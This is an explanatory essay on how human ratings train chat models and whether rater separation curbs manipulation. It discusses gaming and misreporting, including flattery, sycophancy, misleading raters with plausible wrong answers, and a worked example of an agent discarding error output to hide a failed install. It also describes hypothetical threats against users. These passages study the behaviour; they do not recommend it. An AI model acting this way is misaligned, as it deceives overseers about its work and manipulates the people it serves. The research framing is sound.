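# Separating raters from users as a barrier to manipulation in chat model training

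## How people's judgements train a chat model

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from raters, the people who judge their replies. The developer uses many thousands of these judgements to make well-liked replies more likely. In much of the early training, raters were paid contractors who were shown a prompt and ranked candidate replies to it. Rater separation means that raters judge only conversations they took no part in.

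Separating raters from users has a side effect that matters for safety. A chat model could in principle get better ratings by manipulating the person who rates it, for instance by making that person fond of it. If users don't rate the model, making them fond of it doesn't improve its ratings. How far this argument holds, and whether it still applies when companies train on their own users' clicks, depends on how the training works.

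### From text predictor to chat model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the standard training recipe to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022. Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

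Fine-tuning on example answers comes next. People, or in recent practice stronger models, write good replies to a set of prompts, and the developer continues next-token training on those replies. The model now answers questions, but only by imitating these examples, which don't show whether one reply is better than another.

That evidence comes from comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater records which is best. Lambert says a core reason this kind of data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

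Raters cannot score every reply in the last stage of training, which may need hundreds of thousands of scores. So the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It takes in a prompt x and a reply y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). For each comparison in the data, training tries to make this loss small:

−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

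Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the two replies score the same, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred replies and lowers those of rejected ones, with the strongest adjustments where the reward model had the order wrong. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

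Reinforcement learning is the final stage. The chat model gets a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a chat model that trains too hard against it can drift towards text that scores well without being good. Developers counter this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

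reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the reply, and π_start(y | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to it before reinforcement learning began. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The average of the logarithm over the model's own replies is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the usual name "KL penalty".

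### The case of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its data collection in unusual detail. OpenAI later announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so the preferences in the data were partly the researchers' own.

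Customers had typed some of the prompts into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on what they entered. The contractors wrote the rest, because the first model needed instructions to learn from and few people were then sending any to GPT-3.

| Training prompts for | Written by contractors | Written by customers |
|---|---|---|
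| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

For each comparison prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine replies, gave each a mark from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. The reward model learned from the rankings, each of which contained between six and 36 pairs. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. Contractors who judged the same replies agreed about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, which suggests that the models had learned preferences the group shared, not just individual quirks. The largest InstructGPT model also suited those shared preferences, with the contractors preferring it to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of cases.

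The reinforcement learning ran in a bandit setting, named after the slot machine, where each pull brings one payout. The training program drew a customer's prompt at random, the model wrote one reply, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The reply didn't affect which prompt came next. Chat made up about 8% of the customers' prompts by OpenAI's count, and in those prompts the earlier turns were already written, so the model added only one reply. The team set β to 0.02. At that setting, a 100-token reply loses one point of reward if each token has become about 1.65 times as probable as it was at the start of this training.

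### Who writes, who talks, who judges

A rated reply involves up to three roles. Someone writes the prompt, someone may be holding a conversation with the model (the conversing user), and someone judges the reply. One person can fill all of these roles, or a different person can fill each.

For InstructGPT, customers wrote most of the prompts while trying out an earlier model, and contractors who had never met them ranked new replies to those prompts. Contractors wrote a fifth of the comparison prompts themselves, so for these the writer and the judge came from the same team. This did not break rater separation, because the writers had not talked with the model, which would have given it a chance to influence them before the judging started.

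One drawback of separating raters from users is that the user, who best knows whether a reply helped, does not judge it. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that its labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", so a labeler who had only the prompt might misjudge what the user wanted. The team asked labelers to infer the user's intention as best they could and to skip tasks that were very unclear. The labelers also could not see where a reply would be used.

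Some other projects paid crowdworkers to chat with the model and rate it as they went, and in a consumer app the same person usually types the question, reads the answer and clicks the rating button. Whether the prompt writer should also be the rater is still an open question in the field. Lambert credits John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, with inspiring the question. The worry behind it is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Lambert also notes that separating the roles is hard in practice, because a conversation of many turns has to continue in real time, which is difficult if someone else must judge each reply first.

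### Comparisons and thumbs

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. A thumbs signal also takes one click, but it is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, with no alternative on the screen.

Suppose a person's opinion of a reply is the sum of its quality, q, and the person's mood, m. When the same person compares two replies in one sitting, the comparison depends on (q₁ + m) − (q₂ + m), so the mood cancels. A thumbs signal depends on whether q + m exceeds some threshold, so a user who is cheerful or has grown fond of the assistant is more likely to give the same text a thumbs-up. Mood still affects a comparison if it changes what the person looks for, for example by making them prefer a warm reply to an accurate one.

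The winning reply in a comparison is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Comparisons also require the developer to generate and show a second reply, whereas a thumbs button can appear under every message the product sends. Developers can train on thumbs ratings directly. Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, an algorithm for data in which each reply is labelled good or bad without being paired with another.

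### Training incentives and selection

A behaviour has a training incentive if it raises the reward used in training. For InstructGPT, that reward was the reward model's score minus the penalty for drift, and the score reflected the contractors' rankings. A customer's satisfaction affected the reward only to the extent that contractors guessed at it and the reward model learned to reflect their guesses.

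One of InstructGPT's faults was that it hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict what will happen" and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors may then have favoured replies that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference, so training encouraged a behaviour nobody wanted. The team also asked contractors to put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the reward differed from the researchers' aims by design.

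A behaviour can also appear without a direct incentive. InstructGPT often followed instructions in French and other languages although about 96% of its data was English. Removing a training incentive therefore leaves a behaviour's other causes, such as habits from pretraining, in place.

Developers also use judgements for selection, which means choosing between finished models or versions by some measure without using it to adjust any weights. The same preference clicks from an app may train the next model or only help to decide which of two models is better. The InstructGPT team trained its model against a reward model's score and also used that score to pick which fine-tuned version to keep. Two team members also each spent an hour looking for the best text to place before GPT-3's prompts, and the team chose the text that gave GPT-3 the highest score, without changing GPT-3's weights.

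Selecting among versions of a model shapes its behaviour less precisely than reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about what the measure favours, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 scored replies. Selection cannot create a trait that none of the candidates has, but it can preserve one that a candidate already has. If one of the eight flatters people and the measure rewards flattery, the company releases that version, and a company that releases models often makes many such choices.

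### AI graders and checkable answers

Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and coding, a program can supply the reward by checking the final answer or running a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it accounts for a growing share of the computing power developers use after pretraining. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often have another language model grade the responses, sometimes against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt.

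Large developers mix these sources. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's team combined fixed rules, an AI grader given a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The Chinese company Zhipu AI likewise combined rules, human feedback and model feedback in *GLM-4.5* (2025). Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), reports that reward models that output only a score were steady and efficient but easier to exploit through superficial patterns, while language models used as graders were harder to exploit but more erratic. The developers also kept expert human replies as anchors for style, because training on model-written text alone tended to make replies wordy and formulaic.

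Human judgement can also shape an AI grader's scores. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the researchers trained a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when its rubric ranked the report people preferred above the one they rejected. They then used the rubrics to reward the model that writes the reports.

Replacing the human rater with an AI judge does not make the reward safe to maximise. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of AI judge changed the resulting model even when the rubric stayed the same. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The gains were concentrated in criteria that a reply can meet by including something, such as completeness.

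Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a strong bias. AI feedback is also far cheaper. Leading companies haven't disclosed how they balance the two, though Lambert expects human data to remain in use. For open-ended queries with no reference answer, the Qwen3 team used a reward model trained on human preferences to make the chat model more helpful and engaging.

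## Why a rater outside the conversation cannot be won over by a relationship

Several researchers have predicted that a system trained on human approval will learn to manipulate the people who approve of it. Separating raters from users removes one way of doing this.

### The prediction of manipulation

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) gives a detailed version of the prediction. In its scenario, a fictional company trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict and to imitate people, then goes through reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, where human evaluators provide much of the reward. Cotra assumes that Alex comes to understand its evaluators at least as well as a literature student understands how a professor's politics affect the grading.

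Honest work would usually earn Alex a good reward, but telling evaluators what they want to hear would sometimes earn more. Cotra compares this to a barista who gets bigger tips by "turning up the charm", and expects Alex to learn to seem kinder, harder-working and more deserving of sympathy, whether or not it is. Cotra doesn't think this would be a disaster in itself, since employees, advertisers and politicians do the same. She worries that Alex would learn to do whatever earns reward instead of learning to be honest, and that this strategy would become catastrophic once Alex had real power.

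*Emergent deception and emergent optimization* argues that a simple strategy may work best for today's models, while a more complex and less desirable one works better for future models. It defines deception as "fooling or manipulating the supervisor" instead of doing the task. Rater separation does little to prevent fooling, but it rules out some kinds of manipulation.

Research on reward tampering, which means corrupting the process that produces one's reward, covers a more abstract version of this problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where a system influences how people train or update its reward function. In an example from *REALab* (2020), an automated assistant gets its user hooked on games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. According to *REALab*,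 every feedback mechanism is open to this sort of influence, because the assistant's current behavior may change how the user gives feedback later.

When users rate an assistant, it can change the people who rate it, much as a barista can charm the customer who leaves the tip. In InstructGPT's training, the raters were not the users talking to the model, so it could not win them over this way.

### The argument step by step

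The argument has four premises, all about training of the kind InstructGPT went through:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more likely only if the behaviour tended to come with higher reward than the alternatives the model tried.
2. The reward came from judgements of text.
3. The rater met the model only as that text and never talked with it.
4. The model had no information about the rater.

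If these conditions hold, the model could not raise its reward by making the user fond of it, even if the fondness were real, because the user's opinion would not count towards the reward.

The words "tended to come with" in the first premise cover traits that are rewarded by coincidence. If a model's friendly replies also happen to be its most thorough ones, training will at first encourage friendliness even if raters care only about thoroughness. Training can reward thoroughness separately from friendliness only when the model also produces replies that are friendly but careless, or thorough but not friendly.

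For InstructGPT, the second premise holds especially strongly because a finished reward model scored the replies during reinforcement learning. Its weights were fixed and it kept no memory of earlier replies, so the thousandth compliment would get the same score as the first. People were involved again only when the team collected new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a new reward model and retraining the chat model. Most of their comparisons covered replies from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning, though some came from later models that had been.

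A contractor might have read many replies from similar models over several weeks and come to like their manner. This relationship was weak, and it was one-sided because the model could not respond to the contractor. A reply that built up goodwill was also not rewarded for any increase in the scores of later replies.

### Influence through a relationship and influence through content

Relationship-mediated influence raises a rating because earlier interaction has changed the rater, for example by affecting their trust, attachment or mood. Content-mediated influence raises it through the text being rated, which may sound right when it is wrong.

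One way to tell whether a response's unearned advantage comes from the relationship or the content is to imagine giving the same text to a new reader with the same tastes and knowledge but no history with the model. If the rating falls, the difference was due to the relationship. Any unearned advantage that remains is due to the content. Some cases are harder to classify than this test suggests.

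Suppose a reply opens by calling the user's question unusually perceptive. If the compliment raises the user's rating of that reply, the influence is content-mediated, because the compliment is part of the text being rated, even though it works on the user's feelings. If the user is still pleased three turns later and rates a mediocre answer generously, the influence is relationship-mediated. An outside rater has no such goodwill to carry over, because the compliment was for someone else. For the same reason, it affects the outside rater less even when they rate the reply that contains it. Some raters may still like the polite tone, and the model then learns to be polite.

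Suppose a model says that it gets lonely between conversations, and the user then feels guilty about giving it a thumbs-down. That guilt depends on a bond that an outside rater doesn't have. The words might still move the rater, but through their content. They might also lower the model's score. In InstructGPT's evaluations, contractors answered yes-or-no questions about replies, including whether a reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

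A veiled threat is the clearest of these cases. If a user has confessed to an affair and the model says it would be a shame if anyone found out, the threat works because of what the user has disclosed. An outside rater, who has disclosed nothing, reads a threat against a stranger, which most people would mark down. Cotra lists threats and coercion among the ways a deployed model might secure its reward, but these require some hold over the person who provides it. A model could also threaten whoever is scoring the text. That threat would be content-mediated, and would work only on a rater who believed the model could carry it out.

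### One chat scored by two judges

In this invented example, a user asks a model for help planning a market stall and gets five replies, each with some warm personal remarks. The user and a rater outside the conversation judge the quality of the advice identically, on a scale of 0 to 10. Each reply also makes the user fonder of the model, which adds half a point to the user's scores for all later replies.

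| Reply | Quality of advice | User's fondness so far | User's score | Outside reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5.4 | 1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Now suppose the model had left out the personal remarks and used the space for better advice, so that every reply had a quality of 6. Both judges would have given this plain version an average of 6.0, so training on the user's scores would favour the warm version by 0.4 points, while training on the outside reader's scores would favour the plain version by 0.6.

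The incentive to win users over also depends on how the developer assigns credit. The warm remarks in the first reply added half a point to each of the four later scores but nothing to the first reply's own score. If each reply's reward depends on the rating of the whole conversation, training rewards those remarks. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) considers having users evaluate individual actions instead. An action may still change the user's later preferences, but that change does not affect the action's own reward, so training does not encourage the model to cause it. InstructGPT's training also had this property, since each episode ended after one reply.

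Scoring replies one at a time is a separate safeguard from rater separation. A developer can use it even when the user is the judge, but it is incomplete. The user gave the fourth reply 7.5, and 1.5 points of that came from fondness built up by earlier replies. The outside reader, whose score included no such bonus, gave it 6. An algorithm that receives only the user's high score for a warm reply will make similar warm replies more likely.

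### When the user's thanks reach the rater

In a third route, the model influences the user, whose words in the transcript then influence the rater. Suppose the user ends the chat by writing that nobody else has ever taken the idea so seriously, and the rater reads this before scoring. The rater feels no fondness for the model, but may take the thanks as evidence that the advice was good. If that adds more than 0.6 points to the average, the warm version again scores higher.

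Raters normally have good reason to consider the user's reaction, so it is hard to keep that reaction from influencing them. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should use it more. Four of them scored 120 replies from four collections of dialogue for user satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, once without seeing the next message and once with it. The score stayed the same in 46% of cases, fell in 35% and rose in 19%. In one dialogue, the raters gave a 5 to an answer about how hard a climb would be, then lowered the score to 3 when they saw that the other speaker had changed the subject. Seeing the next message made the raters agree more with each other in all four collections. On calls to a bus information line, agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

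The raters were testing their own proposal and had set out to judge satisfaction in light of the user's next message, so seeing that message was almost guaranteed to affect their scores. The more worrying result is that, on 1,250 examples from the bus data, a simple program predicted those scores more accurately from the user's message alone (60%) than from the system's reply alone (56%). Eskenazi and colleagues suggested that a general satisfaction predictor might need only the user's response. A reward model built that way would reward a chat model for making users happy, however it did so.

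Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, ran a larger test in which paid crowdworkers rated 100 replies from conversations about films. Each worker was randomly assigned to see the user's follow-up message or not. Average ratings differed significantly between the two groups for usefulness, interestingness and quality of explanation, but not for relevance. The difference in usefulness was partly by design, because the instructions told workers to rely on the follow-up. Interestingness ratings also changed, although the task description mentions no such instruction for them. Language models given the same task were also sensitive to the follow-up, so replacing the human rater with an AI grader would not prevent the user's follow-up from influencing the ratings.

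The two experiments show that raters and graders use the user's reaction when they can see it, but not that training would teach a model to exploit this. Neither experiment included a user whom a model had deliberately charmed.

InstructGPT's contractors ranked replies that no user had answered yet, so they couldn't see a user thanking the model for any of them. A prompt taken from a longer chat might contain thanks for earlier replies, but all the candidate replies shared that prompt, and nothing the model wrote during training could change it. A user's thanks can influence the rating when raters score finished conversations, or when the developer trains the model over many turns with a real or simulated user and then scores the whole transcript.

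### What works on a rater the model cannot identify

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a limited version of this argument in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They think models can exploit paid annotators and AI graders as well as users, because all of them miss relevant facts and reason imperfectly. But a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it cannot target individual annotators' quirks and can use only tactics that work on average across all annotators.

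Averaging ratings can keep training from rewarding a manipulative tactic. If ten of 40 raters add two points to a sentimental reply and the other 30 take off one, the average effect is (10 × 2 − 30 × 1) / 40, or −0.25 points, so training discourages sentimental replies. A model that could recognise the ten would be sentimental only with them, gaining two points each time and losing none with the rest. Users reveal their susceptibility in what they type to the model, and in simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to single out susceptible users even when they were only 2% of the total.

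Averaging ratings does not correct for weaknesses that most raters share. If nearly everyone gives a confident tone an extra half point, a model can score higher by sounding confident, whoever the rater is. Ouyang and colleagues had a second group of contractors compare InstructGPT's replies with those of other models. These contractors had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original contractors did, but this could be because its replies were better, because both groups shared the same weaknesses, or both.

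Williams and colleagues expect outside annotators to be strictly harder to game than users. Their main exception is annotators who talk to the model themselves, since they reveal things about themselves in the conversation. Anthropic's early data collection worked this way. In the interface Lambert reproduces, the same worker holds the conversation and chooses between two possible answers.

A model can know about raters as a group even if it knows nothing about the particular person reading its reply. The InstructGPT paper describes how OpenAI recruited, screened and instructed its contractors, and later models can learn this from their training text. Cotra expects a model like Alex to know a great deal about evaluators in general, including what they look for and which biases they have. Such a model could tailor its replies to raters as a group.

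Cotra also predicts that if a company switches to more thoughtful evaluators, the model will have an incentive to manipulate those evaluators instead. Switching from users to outside raters likewise leaves the model with an incentive to influence its judge, but it can now do so only through the text. That can sometimes be enough. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which training led models to mislead outside annotators about factual questions and code.

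### Whether raters share the user's feelings

An outside rater might still respond to charm aimed at the user. Developers often ask raters to consider what the user wanted, as OpenAI did, and a rater who imagines being the user may also imagine being flattered or comforted. The rater knows the relationship only from reading the conversation, so the influence would come through its content, but the ratings would still reward many of the same behaviours.

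*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) examines how well outsiders can rate a conversation from a participant's point of view. The researchers recruited 124 crowdworkers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers took the point of view of the person seeking a film and rated each conversation on 18 qualities, such as accuracy, trust and rapport. For each quality, the researchers estimated reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between conversations rather than differences between raters and noise.

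| Quality | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of an average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

By the convention the researchers used, agreement below 0.5 is poor, so outside readers who tried to see the conversation as the user did agreed only weakly about how much rapport there was. Most of the other qualities merged into one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. A conversation that seemed good got high marks for satisfaction, trust and competence. Rapport and humanness were only loosely connected to that impression.

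This suggests that warmth towards the user affects an outside reader's verdict less than the apparent quality of the help does. The evidence is indirect, because both speakers were human, the topic was films, and nobody was trying to build an attachment. The experiment also measured whether readers agreed with each other, not whether they were right about what the film-seeker felt. Reliability was low, at 0.15, but not zero. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of judgements can pick up a preference that is barely visible in any one of them, so if raters lean even slightly towards replies that would charm a user, training may reward charm a little.

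Eskenazi and colleagues saw the distance between outside readers and users as a defect. Readers first scored a reply after seeing only the conversation up to that point. Once they saw the next message, they lowered their scores about twice as often as they raised them. The researchers recommended getting feedback from real users instead, including through thumbs buttons, because they cared whether the agent had helped, and the user knows that best. But having users rate replies also gives the model an incentive to influence them.

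### What a model can learn without an incentive

Even if all four premises hold, a model may still charm people out of habit, because pretraining text includes a lot of flirting, flattery and emotional pressure. When the reward model gives two ways of writing a reply the same score, the KL penalty favours whichever was more common before reinforcement learning. A manipulative habit that raters never notice can therefore survive training. Raters need to see examples of the habit and mark them down to remove it.

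Generalisation is a more serious problem for the argument. A model that learns to please raters through content may acquire a broader tendency to please whoever is present, including users once it is deployed. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviours learned in one setting often appeared in others, but their models were trained on user feedback from the start, so the result doesn't show whether a tendency learned from outside raters would lead a model to build relationships with users. This is less likely when relationship-building isn't directly rewarded, but it remains possible.

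Cotra's forecast depends on this kind of generalisation, since Alex learns a strategy under close supervision and keeps using it where supervision is weak. Separating raters from users would not refute that forecast, because Alex could learn to put reward ahead of honesty from tricks that work through the content of its answers alone. Cotra's scenario also departs from the premises, because Alex's training probably includes many episodes of back-and-forth with people, and the company keeps training deployed copies on the results of their work. If the people in those exchanges also supply the reward, Alex can raise it directly by winning them over.

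## How a model can influence a rater who only reads the text

A rater who has never talked with the model can still misjudge its work. When raters run out of time, lack expert knowledge or see only part of what the model did, training can reward wrong answers that look right.

### Wrong answers that persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

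For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies from two models. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it used a rule to approximate them. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

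People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken judgements | Wrong outputs approved |
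|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column, the false positive rate, covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues report that it rose by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming, meaning percentage points. In both cases, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 1.6 times as often as before, while the models' actual correctness barely improved.

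The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so they had not become careless. On the questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found faults in the original setup that may explain much of the effect. On the question task, the reward model scored answers without seeing the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues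 reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. But they repaired only the Arena version of the question task and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs, but they did not rerun that task. Wen and colleagues defended restricting the information as realistic, because people who judge under time pressure don't check everything either.

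The human evaluations still show that training can make a model better at fooling readers, but the critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, for example in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but they think this experiment provides little evidence about training on outside annotators.

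### Agreeing with someone else's mistake

An outside rater has no personal reason to enjoy seeing a user's opinion confirmed. But the rater may still prefer a reply that agrees with the user if they share the opinion or can't tell that it is wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prompted a model to agree convincingly with a user who believed it, and kept the reply that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096. Crowdworkers, who were not the user and could not look anything up, chose between that reply and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

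The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeable reply higher in 95% of all cases. Because the researchers had asked for misleading replies, the experiment shows what a model skilled at flattery could persuade outside readers to accept, but it doesn't measure how often training produces such a model.

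Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects, although truthfulness also helped. The workers who chose between the replies had held the conversations themselves, so the result doesn't show what outside raters prefer.

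Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, taking into account that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had an AI grader assess how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four replies.

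| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was modest, and it was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. The last column varies much more. Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, strongly favoured replies that backed a mistaken moral claim. We would expect this if people like being told they are right. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who the rater is.

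AI graders can favour agreement too, depending on their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward sycophancy, including empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised these values or played them down. The model gave undeserved agreement about three percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised them. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

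### Errors outside the rater's view

Models that run commands or browse the web do much of their work out of the rater's sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what training rewards when the rater sees only part of that work. In their main example, an assistant has to install a driver for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software for running computations on the card. The rater sees only a log of the output.

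1. The driver installs correctly, which is worth one point to the rater.
2. The CUDA installation fails, which costs five points. The log contains the error message, so the rater values the whole attempt at −4.
3. In another attempt, the assistant adds `2> /dev/null` to the CUDA command, which discards error messages. The installation fails in the same way, but the log mentions only the driver. A rater who assumes that the assistant never tried to install CUDA values this attempt at +1.
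4. The rater prefers the second attempt, so training makes the assistant more likely to discard errors.

A suspicious rater is harder to fool. Suppose that concealing a failure deserves a further penalty of h points, and that a rater who sees no mention of CUDA believes with probability p that the assistant hid a failure. The rater then values the silent log at 1 − p(5 + h), while a log with an honest error message is still worth −4. Hiding the error earns more than reporting it whenever

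p < 5 / (5 + h)

If h is 5, hiding the error raises the assistant's score as long as the rater thinks the chance of a concealed failure is below one half. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their version of the example, and simulated agents switched behaviour exactly at that threshold. If fixing the installation is difficult, discarding the error may be the easiest way for the assistant to raise its score.

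Lang and colleagues define two failure modes by comparing the trained model with one whose behavior has the highest true value. Let G be the true value of what a model did and G_obs the value the rater infers from what is visible. The rater overestimates the model by G_obs − G when G_obs is larger, and underestimates it by G − G_obs when G is larger.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained model causes larger overestimates on average than the best model would, and looks better to the rater.
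- **Overjustification:** the trained model causes smaller underestimates on average than the best model would, but its true performance is worse.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with NumPy, a Python library that leaves no message in the log when it installs successfully. A distrustful rater can't tell whether the assistant installed it or skipped the installation. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to prove that it did the work, but this fills the log with text the rater doesn't want. If the rater is distrustful enough, training favours the cluttered log. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

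If the trained model looks better to the rater than the best model but is actually worse, at least one of two failures must occur. On average, the rater must overestimate the trained model by more than the best model, underestimate it by less, or both. This is because the gap between apparent and true value, G_obs − G, equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, and the average gap must be larger for the trained model than for the best model.

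The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters calculate expected values, which real people don't do. A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs, and this led to the best behaviour in three of four small test cases. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to work out what the rater wanted.

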